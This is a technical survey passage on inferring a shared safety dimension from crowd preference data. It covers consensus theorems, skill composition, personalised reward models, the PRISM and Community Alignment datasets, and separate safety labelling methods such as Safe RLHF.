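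Lin and Brown discuss two weaker versions of their assumption in an appendix. In the first, unsafe actions differ in severity, and users are united only in rejecting those with very large penalties. In the second, users agree on how harmful each action is but tolerate different total amounts of harm. The only trajectories they all reject are then those that exceed the most permissive user's limit.

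### When one group supplies most of the data

Users may also disagree about two trajectories that are equally safe. Lin and Brown's second theorem gives a share of the data above which one type of user decides the ranking. Take a disputed pair from a set of n trajectories, and let N be the number of trajectories that this type ranks strictly between the two. The pooled model follows this type on the pair if its share of the data, p, satisfies

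p > (n − 1)/(N + n).

The formula comes from counting wins. For each user of this type, the preferred trajectory gains at least 1 + N wins over the other. One comes from the direct comparison between the two and each trajectory's tie with itself, and N come from the trajectories in between. Each remaining user can cancel at most n − 1 wins. The type's preference therefore prevails if p·(1 + N) > (1 − p)·(n − 1), which rearranges to the condition above.

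With ten trajectories, the threshold is 0.9 if no other trajectory lies between the disputed pair and 0.5 if all eight others do. A group with slightly more than half of the data can therefore decide between its favourite and least favourite trajectories, even if everyone else disagrees.

To dictate the whole ranking, the group must exceed the threshold for every disputed pair, including the one with the smallest N. That smallest N is always zero. If users disagree about the group's first and last choices, they must also disagree about two neighbours in its ranking, because agreement on every neighbouring pair would imply agreement on the first and last. The group is therefore guaranteed to dictate the whole ranking only if its share is above 90% with ten trajectories, or above 99.9% with a thousand.

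A majority can distort the scores long before that, because each comparison it adds moves the Borda counts towards its tastes. Lin and Brown trained a pooled model on data in which users who wanted a simulated ball to stay still contributed ten times as many comparisons as users who wanted it to move fast. The model scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, as the first theorem predicts, but it also scored slow trajectories well above fast ones.

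### A correct ranking is not a safety reward

Suppose a developer wants a vehicle that drives fast and safely, and has a pooled model from a crowd that mostly prefers driving slowly. The developer combines the pooled score, weighted by ω, with the new task's reward, weighted by 1 − ω.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Pooled score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and safe | 0 | 4 | 4ω |
| Fast and safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
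| Fast and reckless | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5·(1 − ω) |

The pooled model ranks both safe behaviours above the reckless one, as the theorem implies. But fast and safe driving beats slow driving only if ω is below ¼, and beats reckless driving only if ω is above ⅓, so no weight makes it the best option. If the developer knew the true penalty for recklessness, subtracting any penalty larger than 0.5 from the task reward would solve the problem.

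The pooled score can't replace that penalty because it includes the crowd's preference for slow driving. The developer can't simply subtract this preference, because the shift ambiguity makes it unclear which part of the score everyone shares. Lin and Brown acknowledge that their decomposition is not unique. The ranking places everything safe above everything unsafe, but the scores don't show where the boundary is.

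### Composing behaviours instead of rewards

Lin and Brown therefore stop trying to extract the safety penalty. Their method instead learns complete behaviours that different users would approve of and uses the new task to choose among them.

1. An encoder reads a set of 16 comparisons that come from the same user and summarises them as a latent code of four numbers. A reward model uses the code to predict that user's choices. The developer doesn't need to know who the user is or what they want, only that the 16 comparisons belong together.
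2. For each code, the developer trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state. One version of the method, Safe-VPL, trains the policy to maximise the reward for that code. Another, Safe-CPL, fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The resulting behaviours, called skills, pursue different goals, but all of them should avoid unsafe actions because every user penalises those.
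3. The developer freezes the skills and trains a second policy for the new task. At each step, it picks a code, and the corresponding skill chooses the action. This policy maximises only the new task's reward, with a penalty for picking codes unlike those from training.

In the driving example, one skill might be driving slowly and another driving fast, neither recklessly. The vehicle would use the fast skill for the new task. The slow drivers' preference does no harm because it belongs to the unused skill, and there is no weight ω to tune.

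The shift ambiguity is harmless here because the method uses only each user's total reward, which the shift leaves unchanged. Lin and Brown prove that if each skill is optimal for its reward, any mixture of skills is safe. The proof relies on defining safety separately for each action in each state, so that a sequence of safe steps is also safe. If the skills are imperfect, the bound on the expected number of violations grows with the number of switches between skills and shrinks as K increases.

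This argument fails for harms that build up. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a limit of 1 on total harm. One skill causes 1 unit of harm at the first step only, and the other causes 1 unit at the second step only. Each skill alone stays within the limit, but using the first and then switching to the second brings the total to 2. Holding each skill for longer helps but reduces flexibility in the new task.

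A single reckless user is also more dangerous under this method than under pooling. In a pooled model, 99 cautious users can outvote one reckless user. But if the encoder gives the reckless user a separate code, the second policy can select that user's reckless skill, and will do so whenever it earns more task reward, unless the penalty on unusual codes prevents this. Lin and Brown note that a larger crowd is more likely to include such a user.

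Finally, the crowd's skills must be enough for the new task. If everyone drives slowly, the vehicle can't learn to drive fast by combining their skills.

### Six control tasks

Lin and Brown tested the method in six simulated environments. In three of them, a ball has to reach a target, move along a track or travel in a circle while avoiding hazards or walls. In the others, a simulated ant, swimmer or cheetah has to run in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit. Simulated users with different targets, speeds or directions labelled the comparisons, and all had the same safety penalty.

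The comparison methods differ in the safety information they use. The oracle has access to the true penalty, while task-only training uses no safety information. Reward combination adds the pooled score to the task reward, with equal weights in the main test. For safety-only labels, simulated users compare options by the safety penalty alone, and the developer fits a reward model to these comparisons and adds its output to the task reward.

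The table gives averages over the six environments. A reward of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the oracle. A cost of 1 matches the safety violations of task-only training.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task-only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Safety-only labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Reward combination | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

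The comparison between safety-only labels and reward combination is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in their labels. Mixing tastes into the labels lowered the reward by 0.22 and raised the cost slightly. Composing skills recovered about half of the lost reward. Safety-only labels still did better than either skill method, so a developer who can collect separate safety labels has little reason to start from mixed ones.

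Skills beat reward combination largely because of the cheetah, where reward combination scored only 0.44. Across the other five environments, its reward averaged 0.90, compared with 0.92 for both skill methods. In the circle environment, it earned more reward than either skill method and had no violations. The cheetah is also the weakest test of transfer to new tasks, because it can run only forwards or backwards and the simulated users had already labelled both directions.

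The experiments also don't meet the conditions of the first theorem. In the target-reaching environment, users' own rewards are 0 or 1 per step and the labelled segments have 16 steps, so the theorem requires K to exceed 32. Lin and Brown used K = 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the agents to explore. A simulated user could therefore prefer a segment with one violation and 12 steps at the target to a safe segment that never reached it. The low costs suggest that skills can remain fairly safe without a strict consensus, although the experiments didn't test the limits of this.

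In a second test, one type of user contributed ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. Averaged over ten values of ω, reward combination's reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Safe-VPL's reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.92 and Safe-CPL's from 0.92 to 0.91, with costs of 0.04 or less. The average over ω includes weights that no sensible developer would choose, but finding a good weight requires measuring safety violations, and a developer who could do that reliably would have little need to infer safety from a crowd. With a high ω, the agent was safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's.

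Lin and Brown also flipped labels at random. More flips led to more violations but had little effect on task reward. With unlimited data, these flips would not change the pooled ranking, because flipping a fraction ε of the labels turns a win share of P into ε + (1 − 2ε)·P, which preserves the order of the Borda counts as long as ε is below a half. The extra violations therefore probably come from limited data or from errors in learning the skills. Human mistakes about safety may be worse than random flips, because when most annotators overlook a danger, they repeatedly give the same wrong label, and more data would only reinforce the error.

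Using fewer comparisons per user also made the skills less safe, even when the total number of comparisons stayed the same. With a small set, the encoder may receive only a user's choice between two unsafe trajectories, and the model can wrongly infer that the user wants the less dangerous one.

### A small language task

Lin and Brown's language experiment has one prompt, a request to talk about a pet, and three categories of response, A, B and C. Half of the test pairs contain two safe responses. In the other half, one response has a harmful statement added. One simulated user supplies 80% of the comparisons and ranks the categories A, B, C, while the other ranks them C, B, A. Both always prefer a safe response to a harmful one. The two new tasks reward the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B, regardless of harm.

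Task-only training resulted in an average reward of 0.95 and harmful choices in 24% of pairs. Reward combination with ω = 0.25 lowered harmful choices only slightly, to 22% of pairs, with a reward of 0.94. Composing skills eliminated harmful choices but reduced the reward to 0.75.

That reward is about as high as a safe policy can earn in this task. If the harmful statement is equally likely to appear in either response, then in a quarter of all pairs it appears in the category that the task ranks higher. A policy that never picks a harmful response must give up the reward in those pairs, which leaves 0.75. Under this scoring, avoiding harmful responses therefore lowers the reward, and the method seems to have lost almost nothing beyond that.

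The task is easy for skill composition because the two users have opposite rankings. Whichever category the new task favours in a pair, one user agrees, so the second policy only has to choose that user's code. If both users had ranked A above C, no code from training would lead to choosing a safe C over a safe A, so the second policy could not succeed at a new task that rewarded C over A. The method would preserve the users' shared taste in pets in the same way as their shared objection to harm.

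## Do real preference datasets contain separable shared and personal parts?

Lin and Brown simulated their annotators and gave all of them the same safety penalty, so the shared part was certain to exist. A developer doesn't know in advance how much real annotators share. Two public datasets record who made each choice, so researchers can fit a shared part and a personal part and check whether each helps predict new choices.

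### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers asked each of them for two conversations on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn. These answers were more alike than the opening ones, and their ratings were closer together.

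Since few participants judged the same comparisons, differences between their choices may reflect the prompts rather than their tastes.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that language models' responses may also be too similar to reveal what people value. For example, if every response to a user struggling with a loss is secular, a religious annotator's choice can't show that they would have preferred a spiritual one.

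To measure this, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses selected to express different values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences differed substantially within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four independently generated responses included a traditional one. Asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%.

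The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries. The 15,000 figure counts survey participants, not Community Alignment annotators. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so different people judged the same responses much more often than in PRISM.

### A population term and a deviation

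Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, represents each response by a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x,y), taken from an existing reward model. The reward of user u is

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)·V(w̄ + δ_u).

The columns of V are K directions in the space of these numbers. The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and the deviation δ_u is specific to user u. Multiplying V by w̄ gives the population direction, which is used to score responses for the population as a whole. The deviations can be positive or negative, so one user can like what another dislikes.

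The method fits V, w̄ and all the deviations δ_u together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The researchers tuned the two penalty strengths on held-out data, choosing 0.01 for the population direction and 10 for the deviations. After fitting, they set every δ_u to zero, which leaves one reward model for everybody. The resulting change in accuracy shows how much the deviations contributed.

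The Community Alignment sample contains the English comparisons of 200 people, drawn from the annotators who had made at least 50 such comparisons. Half of the 200 had made at least 225. The PRISM sample contains 1,029 people, with about a tenth as much data per person.

### The personal terms added nothing measurable

On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices correctly, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 3 percentage points more. Removing all the personal terms changed accuracy by the equivalent of about six of the 9,010 test comparisons, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports the change as −0.0007 ± 0.0019, but it describes this figure as the effect of removing the terms and elsewhere defines it as the effect of including them, so the sign is unclear.

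The result was the same for the people with the most data, including 37 with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, the population direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than one fitted to somebody else.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested their model on 60 people from Community Alignment left out of training. They kept V and w̄ fixed and fitted only a deviation for each new person.

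| Comparisons from each new person | Population direction only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The population direction was 2.9 points more accurate than the existing reward model on these new people, almost the same gain as on the people it was fitted to. It evidently captures something Community Alignment's annotators share. The personal deviations never helped, and with five or ten comparisons they seem to have mostly fitted noise.

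However, accuracy is a coarse measure of personal differences because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. Ben and Chloe weight safety differently, but both favour the safer response to the blood thinner question, so a model that gave them identical weights would predict the same winner for both. When K is 1, a deviation can change a prediction only by reversing all of a person's preferences, which happened in 13 of 1,000 fits. The null result is therefore evidence against differences that often change which response people favour. It is much weaker evidence about how strongly they favour it, and that strength distinguishes a value with equal weights from one with a common sign.

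### Planted preferences

A null result could also mean that the method can't detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with planted preferences. They simulated 60 users who liked some qualities and disliked others, and who all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. A single direction shared by all users correctly predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a direction fitted to each user predicted 91%.

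These users were much easier to model than people, whose choices would contain far more noise with the same number of comparisons per user. The users' choices followed their rewards exactly, and the researchers left out pairs about which a user was nearly indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction rather than to another user's.

For a second test, the researchers altered the numerical representations of PRISM's real responses. They planted a preference along one direction, with half of the users liking it and the other half disliking it, and gave the method 15 comparisons per user. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that 15 comparisons can be enough when the signal is very strong. The planted signal was half as long as the typical difference between two responses. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions normally accounts for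 about 1/64 of that length, so the signal was roughly 32 times larger than normal. The paper reports no results for weaker signals except zero.

### Four explanations for the null result

The annotators may not differ much in ways that affect their choices between these responses, or the method may have missed their differences. If Community Alignment's annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time, the rate that Xu and Jurgens cite, a perfect model of each person would predict between 75% and 85% of their choices, depending on how the inconsistency was spread across comparisons. The population direction predicts about 67%. The gap could come from personal tastes, shared values that one linear direction can't represent, or both.

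The dataset may also be too small to find the directions along which people differ. With K = 8, V contains 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, and Community Alignment provided about 27,000 training comparisons. The penalties make the fit possible, but they can't replace missing information. Recruiting more people might help more than collecting additional comparisons from the same 200, because everyone's data contribute to V.

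Another possible cause is the representation of the responses, which came from a reward model trained to give each response one score. Such training does little to preserve a quality that half of the annotators like and the other half dislike, because that quality doesn't help predict the pooled choices. Neither test with planted preferences can rule this out, because the researchers planted the preferences as directions in the representation itself, which guaranteed that the method could express them.

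Finally, people may not disagree much on these comparisons. This is plausible for PRISM, because four standard methods did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tried to train models on its responses towards traditional, secular, survival and self-expression values. All four did much better with responses generated to be diverse. Community Alignment has such responses, so this explanation is weaker there. Keeping only the English comparisons probably removed much of the variation between countries, but the survey found large differences within each country too.

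The null result therefore suggests only that a fixed personal direction doesn't improve predictions with this representation and this amount of data. A person could still have stable tastes that depend on the subject, such as wanting brief recipes but long replies about grief. One direction per person would represent those tastes poorly.

### Studies in which personalisation helped

The best evidence from real people comes from PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers two responses to each of 30 prompts and used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. The other 15 comparisons paired GPT-4o's default response with one personalised using those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

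This is good evidence that the procedure improves on the default, but it doesn't isolate the personal part. If most volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, shortening every answer would also have won most comparisons. Testing each volunteer with responses tailored to somebody else would have distinguished shared preferences from personal ones. Eldagla and colleagues did a similar test when they scored one person's choices with another person's direction.

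Shenfeld and colleagues also report large gains on PRISM, using simulated ratings rather than its real ones. Their method, PReF, needs several people to judge the same responses, so they had a language model play the participants and supply 50 judgements per prompt. With ten answers from a new simulated user, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time. The simulated users clearly had different preferences that PReF could learn, but real participants may differ less, or less consistently.

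An error in LoRe's released code casts doubt on its evidence for a large personal effect in the real PRISM ratings. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy with fewer than four examples per user, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected response from its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

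They report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to this error. It's still unclear how the error produced the published numbers, since a pooled model trained on the same files should have been able to use the same clue. An independent replication in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit, with LoRe scoring 60.0% on PRISM and a pooled model scoring 60.1%.

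Lee and colleagues' own method reached 61.8%. It represents each user by a probability distribution instead of a single point, so a user with few or conflicting choices has a wide distribution. The user's weights depend on how close this distribution is to those of 12 base rewards. During training, the method gives less influence to comparisons on which a user's base rewards disagree. They also retrained the whole underlying language model, so their result doesn't depend on a fixed representation.

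The gain of 1.7 points over the pooled model is larger than the variation between random seeds, but it may not come from personal differences. When the researchers replaced their training objective with the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model, even though every user still had personal weights. The method's lead over its best competitor was also largest with only one comparison from a new user, which reveals very little about that person. Both findings suggest that much of the gain comes from better training of the shared parts. The paper doesn't test this by giving every user the same weights (setting δ_u to zero).

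### A shared trait in simulated groups

A method can also use what groups share to compensate for scarce data from one of them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) learns one set of features from all groups and gives each group its own weights on them. The paper compares this approach with MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group. Both methods train the language model for the group with the lowest reward.

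The researchers simulated a majority and a minority that shared one preference. In a film review task, the majority cared only about conciseness, while the minority weighted conciseness at 30% and positive sentiment at 70%. In a mathematics task, both groups weighted correct answers at 20%. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows how well the final models satisfied the minority.

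| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

In the review task, sharing features helped whatever the size of the minority. In mathematics, it helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%. This makes sense if shared features are most useful when a group has too little data to learn its own. The mathematics results are erratic, though. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% one, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

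In the mathematics task, correctness is common in the equal-weight sense. In the review task, conciseness is common only in sign, because the groups weight it at 100% and 30%. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well the models served the minority, not whether any learned feature matched the common trait. Their features can be mixed, like other latent axes, so the gains show that pooling information helps, but not that the method isolated what the groups share.

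### What happens when the deviation penalty is zero

Rotating the latent axes doesn't affect the population direction, but the shift ambiguity does, so the two penalties determine the split between the shared and personal parts. With the penalty strengths that Eldagla and colleagues chose, the population direction is almost exactly the average of the users' directions.

Repeating the analysis with nine deviation penalty strengths, including zero, tested whether this penalty was suppressing the personal terms. When the deviation penalty is zero and the population penalty stays at 0.01, the best population direction is zero, because the deviations can represent everything without a penalty, while any nonzero population direction incurs one. Removing the deviations from this solution would leave a model that scores all responses equally and so can't predict preferences.

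But accuracy changed by only −0.0012 ± 0.0024 in this case, so training must have stopped before reaching the solution the objective favours. Each run stopped when validation performance levelled off, so the starting values and the path of training probably determined the split. Accuracy doesn't measure how much of the shared preference had moved into the deviations, because a population direction 100 times shorter still predicts the same winners.

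The test gives some reassurance about the null result, because training would presumably have continued if larger deviations had kept improving the validation results. But the test doesn't show that the shared part is well defined without the penalty, since the split then depends on when training stops.

### Is the population direction a safety factor?

Eldagla and colleagues built 11 concept directions, including one for safety, from contrasting texts written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared these with a population direction fitted to 941 people from Community Alignment. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

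| Concept | Similarity to population direction | Similarity to existing reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.424 |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.444 |

Seven of the 11 concepts, including the first four in the table, were more closely aligned with the population direction than random directions typically are. Safety was not one of the seven, and its similarity of 0.030 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. On this measure, the population direction is more closely related to sounding confident than to safety.

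The concept directions are not very reliable, however. The researchers regenerated six of them with a different language model and the same prompts. The two versions had a similarity of 0.95 for creativity, 0.76 for confidence, and −0.25 for repetition, which means the two repetition directions pointed partly in opposite ways. With the second model's directions, diversity no longer stood out from random directions. Safety was not one of the six, so nobody knows how much its direction depends on the model that wrote the texts.

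Low similarity also doesn't mean that the population direction is unrelated to safety, because directions with low similarity can still score real responses alike. On Community Alignment, the population direction and the existing reward model have a similarity of only 0.055, almost a right angle, yet their scores for real responses have a correlation of 0.75. Two population directions fitted to separate halves of the annotators had a similarity of 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen because real responses vary much more along some of the 4,096 dimensions than others, so directions that differ mainly in dimensions where responses vary little give similar scores. Testing whether the population direction scores safe responses above dangerous ones would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report this.

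There is also little reason to expect a strong safety signal in these data. PRISM focuses on values and controversy, and Community Alignment on responses that express diverse values. Neither was designed to compare safe answers with dangerous ones, so most pairs may carry little information about safety.

The population direction also transfers poorly between the datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of held-out choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the existing reward model and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment in the same analysis. A value that people hold in general should have transferred better, so the population direction probably reflects a good deal of what each dataset's annotators liked about the specific responses they saw.

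## What data would pin down a safety dimension?

### Asking about safety separately

The most direct remedy is to ask annotators separately which response is safer and which is more helpful. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

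The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the safety judgements train a separate cost model. Naming the quality in the question removes the rotation problem, provided annotators judge only that quality. The safe and unsafe labels also supply a zero point, which comparisons cannot do. The method assumes that the cost C(x,y) satisfies

P(a worker labels y unsafe) = σ(C(x,y)).

A response that half the workers would call unsafe has a cost of 0, whatever the prompt. The developer can therefore compare the safety of an answer about cooking with that of an answer about explosives.

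Workers agreed with one another on 66.53% of safety judgements and 69.00% of helpfulness judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately seems to have increased agreement, but agreement on safety was still only about 17 percentage points above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Workers flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, and 2.45% after the model had been through three rounds of training.

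*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Its 166,800 preference records include separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and single judgements in which annotators weighed the two themselves. A developer needs both kinds because safety labels can show that response A is safer than B, but only an overall preference shows how much that matters to the person choosing.

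Later work has mostly changed how the cost is used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces a limit on average cost with one that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. Neither change can correct a cost model that measures the wrong thing.

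*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a classifier instead of a cost model trained on comparisons, arguing that such a model has to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. Dai and colleagues' safe and unsafe labels partly address this, because the model can still mark both responses as safe by giving them costs below zero. They had also tried using a classifier's output as the cost, and found that it reduced harm much less than their cost model did. The two papers used different data and classifiers, so it remains unclear which method is better.

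Safety-only labels worked better than mixed preferences in Lin and Brown's simulations, but every simulated user meant the same thing by safety, and human annotators may not. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied the 350 conversations in DICES, whose raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. The researchers listed the concepts present in each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and fitted simple rules that predicted each rater's labels.

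The rules suggested that some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the instructions. The analysis appears to include the 19 raters whom DICES excluded for careless work, so it may overstate how often raters misunderstood the task. With only 350 labels per person, different rules could also fit the same rater's labels about equally well.

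A pairwise comparison would cancel out a rater's reaction to the user's message, since both responses answer the same message, but not an objection to changing the subject if only one response changed it.

The word "safe" also leaves open who might be harmed. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, asked annotators to rate harm to themselves and to others. The gap between these ratings was nearly three times as large among White annotators as among Black annotators. For one image whose prompt invoked a racial slur, every Black annotator chose "safe" and every other annotator chose "unsafe". A separate safety question therefore has to specify the harm and the people at risk.

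### Ratings against two thresholds

Absolute judgements can also show how much people disagree about a single response. A Gaussian reward model represents a response by a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that the first of two responses wins is

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons cannot determine r and s. Adding a constant to every mean changes no probability, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Since people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant and the multiplier can even differ between prompts. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether people disagree more about answers on blood thinners than about omelette recipes.

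The remedy is to ask whether each response reaches a low threshold and whether it reaches a high one. Suppose 84% of people find a response at least acceptable and 50% find it good, and set these thresholds to 0 and 1. On the normal curve, these percentages give

(r − 0)/s = 1 and (r − 1)/s = 0,

so r = 1 and s = 1. If 69% find another response acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds provide two equations for two unknowns, which a single threshold could not do.

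This assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds. If people's thresholds vary independently with a standard deviation of v, the method will estimate √(s² + v²) instead of s. A person's general strictness, which would cancel out in a comparison, then looks like disagreement about the response. The thresholds also don't identify safety unless the question is about safety, because people may disagree for any reason.

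In the experiments, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with threshold labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Training data and benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
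| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

The thresholds raised accuracy a lot on RewardBench but little on PPE-P, where the ordinary model trained on MultiPref did best. They also weakened the correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations, as better identification should. But the threshold labels contain information from a second model's scores of each response, which none of the baselines received, so the higher accuracy could come from that information rather than from identifying the variance. Thresholds applied to a model's scores also don't measure how much people disagree.

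Human harm ratings would pin down a safety dimension if they were stable, but they can change with the wording of a request. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined pairs of PluriHarms requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator rated instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

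Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but it is doubtful that this makes the ratings more accurate. The more consistent annotators also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict annotators.

### Pairs that differ only in safety

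Controlled pairs differ only in safety. They can serve as anchor items and don't require a shared rating scale, but they are hard to write. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and has a language model write a response with the opposite safety label. In its example, one response gives the illegal instructions the user asked for and the other refuses. The two responses also differ in helpfulness, length and tone. The pair is useful for training a judge told to look for safety, but an ordinary preference between the responses would mix concern for safety with dislike of refusals.

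Smaller edits give better control over what differs within a pair. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) contains 57 pairs of inputs with the same image and a one-word difference in the prompt that changes the safety label. The equivalent in a preference study would be two responses that differ only in the dose of a drug, although that difference would affect accuracy as well as safety.

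Comparisons involving harmless errors can separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for safety. Suppose the log-odds that people prefer an answer with the correct drug dose to one with a dangerous dose are 2, and the log-odds that they prefer the correct year of the drug's approval to a wrong one are 0.5. If the two mistakes are equally large as errors of fact, accuracy accounts for 0.5 of the 2 and safety for the other 1.5. Someone has to judge whether the mistakes are equally large, and that judgement can't come from the same preferences.

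Edits that leave safety unchanged also help, because they measure tastes and rule out the shift ambiguity. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites preferred responses to neutralise their formatting, length or tone while keeping the content, and measures how far a reward model's scores move. People could judge similar pairs. The edits need checking, because when Oesterling and colleagues had a language model make unsafe texts safe, it sometimes just added a disclaimer.

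Controlled pairs are expensive because experts have to write and check them, and pairs with an obvious answer provide little information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer's information about the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person chooses the safer response. An answer to a pair with p = 95% gives about a fifth as much information as one with p = 50%. The best anchors are pairs in which everyone understands the danger of the less safe response, but some people still choose it for its other qualities.

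### Everyone judges the same comparisons

Many datasets let annotators write their own prompts, which makes it hard to separate people's tastes from the topics they ask about. Suppose nurses ask mainly about drugs and choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time, while other users ask mainly about cooking and choose it 30% of the time. Nurses may like detail, or everyone may want detail about drugs. To find out which, the developer can have nurses judge the cooking answers too. Nurses will still choose the detailed answer about 80% of the time if they like detail in general, and about 30% if the preference depends on the topic.

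A person's background or aims can affect both the prompts they write and the responses they prefer, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes as confounding. Predicting how that person would judge other prompts requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person must have some chance of judging every relevant kind of comparison. The comparisons can use different texts if the researcher can describe them by the features that affect people's choices.

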